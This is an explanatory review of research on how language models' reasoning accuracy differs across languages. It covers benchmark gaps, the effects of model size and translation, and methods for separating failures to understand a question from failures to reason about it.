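The accuracy gap between two languages shrinks when scores are very low, just as it does when they are very high. If a model's log-odds of answering correctly are always 0.77 lower in the harder language, then scores of 4%, 50% and 96% in the easier language correspond to about 2%, 32% and 92% in the harder one. As the model improves, the gap grows from 2 points to 18 and then falls to 4. This could account for much of the widening and closing that Torres-Camps and colleagues found on the Kangaroo problems.

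MGSM problems require a numerical answer and are not multiple choice, so a model that guesses scores close to zero. *mCoT* (2024), a study of training models to reason consistently across languages, reports MGSM scores for Meta's Llama 2. The English score was 19.6% for the model with 7 billion parameters and 34.4% for the one with 13 billion. The Swahili score was 2.4% for both, or six of 250 problems. The gap nearly doubled, from 17 points to 32, because only the English score improved.

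On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score expected from guessing. If a model can't solve the problems in two languages, correcting for guessing won't reveal a difference between them.

### Size and the ability to follow instructions

In PluraMath, Hämmerl and colleagues tested 27 models in four groups: nine with at most 4 billion parameters, nine with between 7 and 35 billion, six larger open-weight models, and three closed models. The high-resource languages in the comparison were English, German, Russian and Spanish.

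Harder problems count for more, so a model that solved every problem at the easiest of the four levels and none of the others would score only 6.7%. Only GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models consistently scored above zero at the higher levels, so most scores are near the bottom of the scale. The table shows a few of these scores.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | High-resource | 18 other languages | Gap |
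|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 8 | 10.0% | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 | 3.9% | 3.5% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | 16.2% | 15.7% | 0.5 |

Among these five models, the gap is smaller in those with more than 8 billion parameters. Hämmerl and colleagues report the same tendency across their 27 models: small models were often unstable across languages, while large recent ones were much steadier. They also state that larger models consistently did better, but Ministral-3-8B beat Qwen3-235B in both groups of languages with about a thirtieth of the parameters.

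The limit on the length of replies may explain this reversal. Qwen3-235B put a final answer in the required box in fewer than a third of its replies in high-resource languages. Native speakers who read a sample of replies found that, in every group of languages, models often ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning. GPT-5.4 used an average of 317 tokens in high-resource languages and 371 in the others, so the limit rarely affected it.

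Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that strong results are mainly associated with a general ability to follow instructions. They found that a model's accuracy correlated only moderately (0.45) with the quality of its translations. But the scoring program counts any reply without a boxed answer as wrong, so a model's accuracy can't exceed the share of its replies that contain one. This rule alone would make accuracy and format compliance rise together. The study doesn't estimate the effect of size among models that follow the format equally well, so it doesn't show whether large models have smaller gaps because they reason better or because they finish and format their answers.

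### Separating size from training data, post-training and date

Larger models are often newer, and their developers may have trained them on more text or in a different way. PaLM gives the cleanest test of size alone because all three models were trained on the same amount of text in each language. The 540-billion-parameter model solved 35.2% of the Swahili problems, and the 62-billion-parameter model solved 9.6%. However, PaLM is only one family of models, and the gap to English did not shrink in percentage points.

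Another result from Shi and colleagues shows how much factors other than size can matter. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 53.6% in English, not far below the largest PaLM's 62.4%. It averaged 34.7% in the other high-resource languages and 7.2% in the low-resource ones, a gap of 27.5 points compared with PaLM's 3.0. GPT-3 could accept only short prompts, so its prompts in Thai, Telugu and Bengali contained just one solved example. This doesn't explain the difference, because PaLM's gap was still only 4.9 points when it was given one example in every language. Other possible explanations include differences in the two models' training text and tokenizers, and an undisclosed difference in size.

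Differences between families are just as large among newer models. Among the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that Enevoldsen and colleagues ran without a reasoning mode, the gap between English and the other languages was 47.6 points for OLMo 2, 41.1 for IBM's Granite 3.2, 19.8 for Qwen 2.5 and 9.9 for Qwen3. Compared with the 7-billion Qwen 2.5, the gap is 13 points smaller for the 72-billion version and 10 points smaller for the 8-billion Qwen3, which is almost the same size.

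Newer models don't always have a smaller gap, either. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, from 2026, has a gap of 16.8 points, compared with 13.1 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, from 2025, although their English scores differ by less than one point.

Larger models also tend to be strong and weak in the same languages as smaller models from the same family. Huang and colleagues ranked the languages by score for the smallest and largest versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On most tasks, the rank correlation between the two sizes was above 0.7. We would expect this if the mix of training text, which developers usually share across a family, determined which languages a model is good at, and size mostly raised scores across all languages.

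Post-training can change a model's multilingual ability without changing its size. BenchMAX includes versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek trained further on the written reasoning of its R1 model, a process called distillation. The next table gives the average mathematics score across all 17 languages before and after distillation.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Original | After distillation |
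|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 63.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 63.4% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 77.7% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 83.8% | 82.8% |

The small models lost 7 to 17 points, while the large models lost at most one. Huang and colleagues observed that the small models tended to repeat themselves when reasoning in languages other than English. Larger size may therefore help a model keep its accuracy in other languages after post-training that doesn't suit them, although the averages don't show how much of the loss was outside English.

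Using more computation on each answer sometimes narrows the gap as much as using a larger model. On the arithmetic problems of Enevoldsen and colleagues, turning on reasoning mode cut the gap of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 13.1 points to 7.6, the same as that of the 14-billion-parameter version without reasoning. For the same amount of computation, however, choosing a larger model often reduced the gap more than having a smaller one reason at length. A large model with reasoning had the smallest gap of all.

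Harder problems can reverse the effect. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, used software to translate 30 problems from a difficult American contest into 54 other languages. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason at length in many languages, then set how many tokens it used to reason. Longer reasoning raised its score by 20 points in English but by an average of 1.9 points in the other languages, so the gap widened.

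Son and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a model wrote several solutions and a much larger model chose the best. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the English score rose from 16.7% with two solutions to 36.7% with eight, while in the other languages the extra solutions made little difference and sometimes lowered the score. They suggest that the small models seldom produced a good solution for the larger model to choose in those languages. The English gains are imprecise because they amount to only six problems each, but the contrast with school arithmetic fits a floor effect, in which extra reasoning helps only with problems the model is capable of solving in that language.

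These comparisons leave out most of the strongest models. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested nothing above 72 billion parameters. They also excluded mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, because their sizes are hard to compare with other models' sizes. Developers of closed models rarely publish sizes, so outside researchers can measure the gaps in those models but can't attribute them to size.

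## Do the strongest models reason equally well in every language?

It is still unclear whether the strongest models reason equally well in every language. On exam questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, scores almost as high in Swahili and Yoruba as in English, but the exam results leave little room for a gap to appear. On long puzzles, a cheaper model from the same year scored up to 61 points lower in Arabic than in English, but the strongest models weren't included in those results.

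### What would count as equal

A model's performance is nearly language-agnostic if its accuracy barely changes with the language of the question. Good evidence for this would be a small accuracy gap between English and languages with very little text online, on a test where the model still makes a fair number of mistakes in English.

Each of the earlier results has a limitation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap on the Kangaroo problems was under one point and the test was hard enough to show a larger one, but only three of the languages were low-resource. The strongest models' scores on the repaired MGSM were too close to perfect to show a gap. GPT-5.4's gap on PluraMath was half a point, but it scored about 16%, near the bottom of the scale.

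The test also has to be large. With n problems in each language and accuracy near p, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two languages is roughly

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. At 90% accuracy, this is 17 points for 25 problems, 5 points for 250 and 1 point for about 6,900. Matched problems shrink the margin somewhat, because the same problems tend to be hard in both languages.

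### School questions in 43 official translations

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds around the world in reading, mathematics and science. Translators and reviewers prepare every question so that results from different countries are comparable. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) uses 25 of the published multiple-choice questions, 11 in mathematics and 14 in reading, in 43 official translations. It includes only questions that need no picture and languages with a complete set of translations. It also includes a second version of each question, made with Google Translate.

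They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-5.1 also answered without reasoning in two conditions, one with the question given normally and one with it repeated. Opus 4.5 has no setting for answering without reasoning, so the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 took its place in those conditions. Each model answered every question five times in each condition, giving 107,500 answers in total.

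The table gives accuracy on the official translations for a selection of the languages.

| Language | GPT-5.1, no reasoning | GPT-5.1, high effort | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.8% | 96.8% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| German | 81.6% | 100.0% | 85.6% | 96.8% |
| Spanish | 82.4% | 90.4% | 87.2% | 98.4% |
| Greek | 79.2% | 90.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Thai | 84.0% | 96.8% | 85.6% | 94.4% |
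| Kazakh | 74.4% | 92.8% | 80.0% | 93.6% |
| Georgian | 80.0% | 99.2% | 84.8% | 100.0% |
| Basque | 80.8% | 96.0% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| Icelandic | 73.6% | 92.0% | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| Average of all 43 | 78.9% | 95.7% | 87.5% | 96.6% |

At high effort, GPT-5.1 scored between 90.4% and 100% depending on the language, and Opus 4.5 scored between 88% and 100%. A language's share of crawled web pages explains little of this variation. GPT-5.1 scored higher in nine languages than in English, and it scored 90.4% in Spanish but 99.2% in Georgian. Basque and Icelandic each make up less than 0.05% of crawled pages. Both models scored close to their averages in Basque and about 4 to 5 points below them in Icelandic.

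These differences come from very few questions. One question is worth 4 points, so the 12 points that Opus 4.5 lost in Greek equal three questions missed in all five runs. If GPT-5.1 had the same 95.7% chance of a right answer every time, its scores in the 43 languages would still vary with a standard deviation of about

√(0.957 × 0.043 / 125) = 1.8 points,

where 125 is the number of answers per language. The actual standard deviation is 2.4 points, so chance could account for more than half of the variance.

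The languages with low accuracy also differ between the two subjects. Across languages, the correlation between mathematics and reading accuracy was 0.21 for the Claude models and −0.32 for GPT-5.1. We would expect a model that is generally weak in a language to do badly in both subjects. However, reading scores were 95% or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate.

The scores also leave little room for languages to differ. Across all settings, the Claude models correctly answered 99% of the questions at PISA's four lower difficulty levels and 80% of those at the top two. The nine questions at the top two levels account for about 94% of the mistakes, so they provide most of the information about differences between languages. The OECD publishes the questions on its website, so the models may also have seen them in training.

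The two developers' results without reasoning are not comparable. GPT-5.1 wrote about 11 tokens per answer, little more than a letter, while Haiku 4.5 wrote about 525 because its instructions required it to put text in a reasoning section first. Haiku's scores therefore show how a smaller model performs when it does reason. Repeating the question raised GPT-5.1's average without reasoning from 78.9% to 84.2%.

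Sapenov and Savelka found that machine translation didn't lower the scores. At high effort, Opus 4.5 scored 97.4% on the machine translations and 96.6% on the official ones, and GPT-5.1 scored 96.1% and 95.7%. They suggest using machine translation to extend the test to hundreds more languages. But Google Translate is probably least reliable in the languages where a gap is most likely, and none of those are among the 43 tested, which include no South Asian or sub-Saharan African language.

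Sapenov and Savelka conclude that the leading models can reason in all 43 languages about as well as one would expect of a 15-year-old, though they give no pupils' scores on these questions for comparison. The results rule out a large failure in any of the 43 languages, such as the 44-point drop in Wolof that Xuan and colleagues found for Qwen3-235B, but they can't show whether the remaining gaps are zero or five points.

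### What the developers report

Developers usually test multilingual ability with translations of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* lists scores for its current models on Global-MMLU, which has versions in 42 languages. The page covers English and 14 other languages and gives each score as a percentage of the same model's English score. The table shows what percentage of its English score each model loses in seven of these, with the most capable model on the right.

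| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| French | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Hindi | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Bengali | 4.6% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Swahili | 6.0% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Yoruba | 13.0% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 1.5% |

Every model scores lowest in Yoruba, and weaker models lose more accuracy there. Fable 5.2 loses 1.5% of its English score in Yoruba, and Haiku 5.5 loses 13%. In French, they lose 0.4% and 2.3%.

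Because the page doesn't give the English scores, we can't convert these percentages exactly into points. If a model scores E in English and a fraction r of that in another language, the gap is

E × (1 − r).

If Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 both scored 92% in English, Fable 5.2 would score 1.4 points lower in Yoruba and Haiku 5.5 would score 12.0 points lower. Fable 5.2 would give about 9 wrong answers in 100 in Yoruba and Haiku 5.5 about 20, compared with 8 in English for both. Since the English score can't exceed 100%, Fable 5.2's gap with English is at most 1.5 points in any of the 14 languages.

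Anthropic excludes questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model left unanswered, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. This is larger than Fable 5.2's 1.5% gap between Yoruba and English. If 1.7% of the Yoruba questions and none of the English ones were excluded, and the model would have failed all of the excluded questions, its Yoruba score would fall from 98.5% to about 96.8% of its English score. Anthropic also ran every model at maximum effort, so the gap may be larger at lower effort settings.

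The gap between English and languages such as Swahili and Yoruba has probably shrunk quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* still listed older models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which reached 89.8% of its English score in Swahili and 80.3% in Yoruba. The weakest model on the page reached 52.7% in Yoruba. The later Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 98.3% in Swahili and 96.3% in Yoruba.

But the test also changed. The older scores came from professional translations of MMLU, while part of Global-MMLU is machine-translated, as Sapenov and Savelka point out. Du and colleagues found that models do better on translations made by a language model than on human ones, so part of the improvement may come from easier text.

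Other developers' documents give less detail about individual languages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card from February, gives one average over all languages for each of five models: 92.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, 91.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 89.6% for GPT-5.2 and 89.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An average can hide a large gap between languages. A model that scored 93.5% in 13 languages and 81% in a fourteenth would also average 92.6%.

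OpenAI tested GPT-5, released in 2025, on MMLU in 13 languages. Slator, a language-industry news site, reports in *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* that the reasoning version did slightly better than OpenAI's earlier o3 in eight languages, including Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. It did slightly worse in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Four of those five have a lot of digital text, so the small gains were mostly in languages where models had been weaker.

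Some developers also use questions that local experts wrote in each language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety and capability report, gives the model's average accuracy on two such tests. INCLUDE draws on regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages, and MILU tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. These tests avoid translation errors, but their questions differ between languages, so they are better for comparing models than for measuring the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Both also depend heavily on local knowledge, which a model can lack even if it reasons well.

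Public scores are scarcest for the languages where a gap is most likely. Global-MMLU includes Igbo and Chichewa, but the only sub-Saharan African languages on Anthropic's documentation page are Swahili and Yoruba. In August 2024, OpenAI published results on about 520 questions in five African languages. GPT-4o mini, a small model, scored 93.9% in English, 58.5% in Hausa, 42.7% in Amharic and 37.4% in Northern Sotho. Fable 5.2's result in Yoruba suggests that the best models have improved a great deal since then, but they may not do as well in Northern Sotho, which has far fewer speakers than Yoruba.

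### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

Exam questions have a fixed difficulty, so a test that leaves headroom this year may not next year. The puzzles that Jain and colleagues generate from templates can be made as long as necessary. One of the five types follows a travelling merchant whose wealth w changes with each transaction:

w(t + 1) = a(t) × w(t) + b(t).

All the numbers lie between −9 and 9, so each step is easy arithmetic. The prompt gives the transactions in jumbled order, and the model has to find the next one at each step. Most models received between 100 and 600 transactions. In another puzzle, the model has to rank players from the results of 100 to 400 matches.

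Jain and colleagues fitted a curve to accuracy as the puzzles grew longer. At complexity c, such as the number of transactions, accuracy is

f(c) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, γ is the lower incomplete gamma function, r reflects how often the model slips in a single step, and q reflects how many plausible wrong tokens it could write at each step. The formula is the probability that an accumulated error, which grows in proportion to rc², stays below a fixed limit. It fitted the data closely, with R² above 0.97 for every model and puzzle.

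The formula shows why a gap can vanish on easy tests. Take the simplest case, q = 2, where it reduces to

f(c) = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

Suppose a hypothetical model's error rate r is twice as high in Hindi as in English. Its Hindi accuracy is then

1 − √(1 − English accuracy).

The gap between the model's English and Hindi accuracy is largest on puzzles of intermediate length. On puzzles short enough for 99.99% accuracy in English, the model gets 99% in Hindi. On longer puzzles, where it gets 99% in English, it gets 90% in Hindi. The gap peaks at 25 points, when accuracy is 75% in English and 50% in Hindi. It shrinks on very long puzzles because the model fails in both languages.

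If a newer version of the model halves both error rates, the largest gap is still 25 points, but it occurs on longer puzzles. The largest gap shrinks only if the error rate in Hindi falls by a larger factor than the one in English.

The team tested four models in English and six other languages, with 35,000 prompts per model. The next table summarises the 30 combinations of puzzle and language for each model. Each gap is again the widest one between the fitted curves, and it counts as clear if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard deviation.

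| Model | Average gap, in points | Clear gaps in favour of English | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.6 | 18 of 30 | 53 (Hindi, rooms and keys) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7 | 18 of 30 | 61 (Arabic, merchant) |
| GLM-5.1 | 7.1 | 11 of 30 | 44 (Tamil, rooms and keys) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.4 | 11 of 30 | 21 (Arabic, merchant) |

English was clearly ahead in 58 of the 120 combinations of model, puzzle and language. Another language was clearly ahead in only one, the shortest-chain puzzle in Chinese for GLM-5.1. Averaged over the models and puzzles, accuracy was lower than in English by 14.9 points in Telugu, 14.1 in Tamil, 13.0 in Hindi, 12.5 in Arabic, 8.5 in Japanese and 5.8 in Chinese. Arabic has far more web pages than Tamil, but the models did only slightly better in Arabic.

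The gaps depend heavily on the puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash had clear gaps in all six languages on the rooms-and-keys puzzle, but none on a version where each key leads to one of two rooms with given probabilities. Flash-Lite had a 61-point gap in Arabic on the merchant puzzle but no clear gap in any language on the shortest-chain puzzle. A test with only one kind of problem could therefore show a large gap or no clear gap for the same model.

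The puzzles don't resemble most everyday requests. Jain and colleagues argue that a lower score on them in one language is enough to show that a model is weaker in that language, but that equal scores wouldn't show that it is equally good in both, since it could still miss nuance or write badly.

Three of the four are Google models that rank below the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team didn't test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the company's most capable broadly deployed model. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, had smaller gaps than the closed Gemini 3 Flash, so a strong model doesn't necessarily have a small gap. Jain and colleagues link Gemma's smaller gaps to Google's emphasis on multilingual ability in Gemma 4.

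### The price of an answer in each language

Equal accuracy wouldn't make a model equally useful in every language if the same answer cost more in some of them. Sapenov and Savelka added up the cost of the tokens that each model read and wrote. With the Claude models, Thai questions took 2.71 times as many input tokens as English ones and 2.01 times as many output tokens, which include the reasoning. Developers charge more for output tokens, so the total cost lay closer to the second figure, at 2.22 times the cost in English. If s is the share of the English cost that comes from reading the question, then

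2.71s + 2.01(1 − s) = 2.22,

which gives s ≈ 0.3. About 70% of the English bill therefore pays for the model's own writing.

Thai speakers would pay more and get worse answers, since the Claude models' accuracy in Thai, averaged over all settings, was 5.1 points lower than in English. GPT-5.1 cost 1.69 times as much in Greek as in German and was 5.3 points less accurate. Across the 43 languages, the correlation between cost and accuracy was −0.48 for the Claude models and −0.34 for GPT-5.1. Both are significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.30 in either direction. Scarce training text could explain both the higher cost and the lower accuracy, as in Lundin and colleagues' study of African languages.

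The length of the Claude models' reasoning correlated strongly with the length of the question (0.95), while the correlation was much weaker for GPT-5.1 (0.33). One possible reason is that the Claude models often reason in the language of the question, where each sentence takes more tokens. But when Claude was given the same Kazakh question twice, it reasoned once in Russian and once in Kazakh, and reached the same answer both times. Sapenov and Savelka noticed this only because one of them reads both languages.

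More reasoning helps a little. Going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by two points for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but Opus 4.5 wrote 4.4 times as many tokens and GPT-5.1 wrote 6.4 times as many. School questions cost an average of about 0.7 cents per answer for the Claude models and 0.3 cents for GPT-5.1. The long puzzles cost Jain and colleagues more, at roughly 6 cents per prompt for Gemini 3 Flash (about $2,100 in total) and 20 cents for GLM-5.1 (about $6,900).

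On those puzzles, longer reasoning might never close the gap. In preliminary checks, Jain and colleagues found no clear relationship between how long a model reasoned in a language and how far it fell behind English. Token premiums didn't clearly predict the gap either. GLM-5.1's token use for the same puzzle varies widely across languages, yet its average gap was less than half that of Gemini 3 Flash.

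## Do models fail to understand the question or fail to reason about it?

Models fail in both ways, depending on the language they reason in. Most reason in English whatever the language of the question, and most of the accuracy they then lose in low-resource languages comes from misunderstanding the question. Models that have to reason in the language of the question lose much more accuracy on long problems, unless they have been trained extensively to do so.

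### What each explanation predicts

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a misread question. In a Korean problem, a candle gets 2 centimetres shorter every hour, and the question is how much shorter it gets between 1 pm and 5 pm. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning in English, misread the candle as a matchstick and the hour as a minute. It multiplied 240 minutes by 2 and got 480 centimetres instead of 8. Its arithmetic was correct. In a reasoning failure, the model would instead read the problem correctly and make a mistake in a later step.

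Researchers can separate failures of understanding from failures of reasoning by changing either the language of the question or the language the model reasons in, while keeping the other fixed. If a model misreads Swahili questions, translating them correctly into English should restore its accuracy. If it understands the questions but reasons badly in Swahili, its accuracy should recover when it reasons in English about the same Swahili questions.

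The two explanations also differ on long problems. Suppose a model understands a share q of the questions and gets each of n steps right with probability s. If it always fails when it misreads a question or gets a step wrong, its accuracy is

a = q × sⁿ.

If q = 1 and s = 0.99 in English, the model solves 90% of 10-step problems and 37% of 100-step problems. If it misreads a fifth of the questions in another language, it solves 72% and 29%, which is four-fifths of its English accuracy at both lengths. If it instead reads every question correctly but s falls to 0.98, it solves 82% and 13%, which is nine-tenths of its English accuracy on the short problems but only about a third on the long ones. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so the formula is only a guide.

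### Splitting the gap into parts

Kang and colleagues divide a model's work into understanding the question, reasoning in English and writing the final reply in the language of the question. They tested Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in ten languages on three difficulty levels of PolyMath and the science questions from a smaller version of MMLU-ProX.

The gap for a language is the model's highest accuracy in any language minus its accuracy in that one. To measure the part due to misunderstanding, the team kept the original question in the prompt but started the model's chain of thought with a correct English translation, worded as if the model had worked out the meaning itself. To measure the part due to writing the reply, they took the answer from the chain of thought instead of the reply. They attributed the rest of the gap to reasoning.

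The two changes can overlap, so the team averaged the gain from each one over both orders of making them. If S₀ is the normal accuracy, S_U the accuracy with the translation, S_T the accuracy with the answer taken from the chain of thought, and S_UT the accuracy with both, the part due to understanding is

φ_U = ½[(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)].

On the easiest PolyMath problems, Qwen3-4B scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili, a gap of 67.2 points. Its Swahili score was 88.0% with the translation, 31.7% with the answer taken from the chain of thought and 90.1% with both. Therefore

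φ_U = ½[(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] ≈ 58.6 points,

or 87% of the gap. Writing the reply accounts for 3% and reasoning for the remaining 10%.

The next table shows the same calculation for models of other sizes. The last column gives the share of the Swahili gap due to failures to understand the question.

| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili with English translation | Due to understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
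| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 7.2% | 67.7% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5% | 29.3% | 88.0% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 61.3% | 93.3% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2% | 73.3% | 92.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0% | 78.7% | 88.8% | 55% |

Larger Qwen models benefit less from the translation. It adds 60 points for the smallest model and 19 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Much of the improvement in Swahili with model size therefore comes from understanding the language better.

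Kang and colleagues combine the languages, weighting each by the size of its gap, and find that understanding is generally the largest part of the combined gap. For Qwen3-4B on the easiest problems, they attribute about 71% of the combined gap across the nine non-English languages to understanding, 26% to reasoning and 2% to writing the reply. Swahili alone accounts for 44% of the combined gap. In German, where the gap is only 8.5 points, understanding accounts for about a fifth of it.

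The part labelled reasoning is whatever is left over, so it includes anything else that lowers scores. For example, PolyMath's German version has at least one faulty problem, and a faulty question stays in the prompt even when the model also gets the correct English one. The split may therefore overstate reasoning failures in languages with small gaps.

Two further results support the view that models fail to understand the question. Across ten languages and five models, how well a model translated a language into English had a correlation of 0.95 with its score on the easiest problems. The gap between languages also changed little with difficulty. Without the translation, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy across the languages was 82% of its best-language score on easy problems, 89% on medium ones and 85% on hard ones. With the translation, it was 95% or 96% at every level. This is roughly what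 the formula predicts if the model misreads some questions and reasons equally well about the rest.

These results make it unlikely that harder reasoning causes most of the Swahili gap in models that reason in English. They provide no evidence about reasoning in Swahili, because nearly all the chains of thought were in English. The split also covers only mathematics and science.

### Translating only the questions a model misreads

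If misreading causes most of the gap, translating every question should close most of it, as it did for two small models on the Kangaroo problems. But translation costs money, and the model understands many questions without it, so Kang and colleagues tried to detect misread questions automatically.

They labelled a question understood if the model answered it correctly without the translation, and misread if it did so only with the correct translation. They dropped questions that the model got wrong both ways. Some labels must be wrong, because a model's answers vary between runs and it may get a question right on the second attempt by luck.

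The best detectors were trained on examples. One of them, a small neural network that read Qwen3-4B's activations at the end of its chain of thought, reached a balanced accuracy of 85.5% on the easiest PolyMath problems. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misread questions that a detector catches and the share of understood questions that it does not flag, so random guessing scores 50%. Asking Qwen3-4B whether it had understood gave 61.6%, worse than guessing from each language's failure rate (66.2%).

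The team's method, Selective Translation, uses GPT-4.1 to translate the questions that the detector flags, and the model tries them again. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average accuracy in the ten languages.

| Method | Easiest PolyMath problems | Questions translated | Science questions | Questions translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 81.1% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| Selective Translation | 88.0% | 19% | 74.3% | 21% |
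| GPT-4.1 translates everything | 89.4% | 100% | 76.5% | 100% |
| Correct reference translation | 91.9% | 100% | 77.4% | 100% |

On the PolyMath problems, Selective Translation captured 83% of the gain from translating everything while translating a fifth of the questions. On the science questions, it captured 42%. The amount of translation it avoids also depends on the language. The detector sent 86% of the Swahili problems to the translator and 4% of the Spanish ones. For gpt-oss-20b, which has a smaller gap, the method added 0.9 points on PolyMath and nothing on the science questions.

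The detector usually acts after the model has already reasoned at length about a question it misread. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, instead trained the model to call a translator during its reasoning. Their method, LUAR, first estimates which questions need translation. The model attempts each training question four times with the translation and four times without. If d and t are the shares of correct answers without and with it, the question counts as needing translation when

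t ≥ d + 0.5.

The model then learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. A correct answer without a translator call earns 1 point. A correct answer with a call earns 1.1 if the question needed translation and 0.9 if it did not. A wrong answer earns 0. The training questions were in Arabic, Thai and Swahili, so this training did not include the other languages in the test.

The next table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The overall average covers four tests and ten languages, including Yoruba and Zulu. The scores for individual languages are from the easiest PolyMath problems.

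| Method | Overall average | Questions translated | Relative cost | Swahili | Telugu | Yoruba | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 44.9% | 0% | 1.00 | 32.5% | 66.7% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no translator | 46.0% | 0% | not given | 29.6% | 65.6% | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| Selective Translation | 52.7% | 36% | 1.57 | 52.5% | 69.9% | 58.9% | 78.4% |
| LUAR | 54.4% | 20% | 0.93 | 89.6% | 68.0% | 56.3% | 87.2% |
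| GPT-4.1 translates everything | 55.4% | 100% | 2.02 | 84.8% | 81.9% | 78.4% | 88.5% |

LUAR's accuracy was within a point of translating every question, at less than half the cost, partly because it shortened the model's reasoning. But in Yoruba, it translated just 61% of the questions that the original model reliably solved only with a translation. In Telugu, it gained one point, while translating everything gained 15.

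The second row distinguishes between the two explanations. Reinforcement learning without a translator gave the model practice in solving problems, but its Zulu accuracy stayed near 7%. Giving the model a translation of the question raised its accuracy to almost 90%. The reinforcement learning didn't fix the model's failure to understand the question.

Both methods rely on GPT-4.1, a stronger model that already reads these languages. They would help less for a language that no available system translates well.

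### Reasoning in the language of the question

A user who speaks only Swahili can't check a chain of thought written in English. Several teams have therefore forced models to reason in the user's language and measured how much accuracy they lost.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested models on 370 questions in 11 languages, drawn from MGSM, from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. Instructions alone often failed to make the models reason in the requested language. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, one of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, did so on only 46% of the AIME questions. When asked to reason in French, it nearly always used English.

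The team then started the chain of thought with a sentence in the requested language stating that the model would think in that language. This raised the share to 98%. The table shows the effect on accuracy for four sizes of the same series.

| Parameters (billions) | AIME, instruction only | AIME, forced | MGSM, instruction only | MGSM, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 28.6% | 21.8% |
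| 7 | 17.4% | 8.3% | 50.5% | 48.9% |
| 14 | 27.2% | 14.4% | 68.1% | 63.9% |
| 32 | 25.5% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 71.7% |

Forcing the models to reason in a particular language reduced their accuracy on the contest problems by a third to a half. On school arithmetic, the 32-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy. Qi and colleagues conclude that the loss shrinks as models grow, but on AIME it rose from 2 points to 13 before falling to 9. The questions stayed the same, so misreading them can't explain these losses.

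Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, measured both kinds of loss in the same models. They compared English questions with English reasoning, questions in another language with English reasoning, and questions in another language with reasoning in that language. The nine other languages were Chinese, French and Japanese (high-resource), Afrikaans, Thai and Latvian (mid-resource), and Marathi, Telugu and Swahili (low-resource). They based the resource levels on mC4, a collection of web text.

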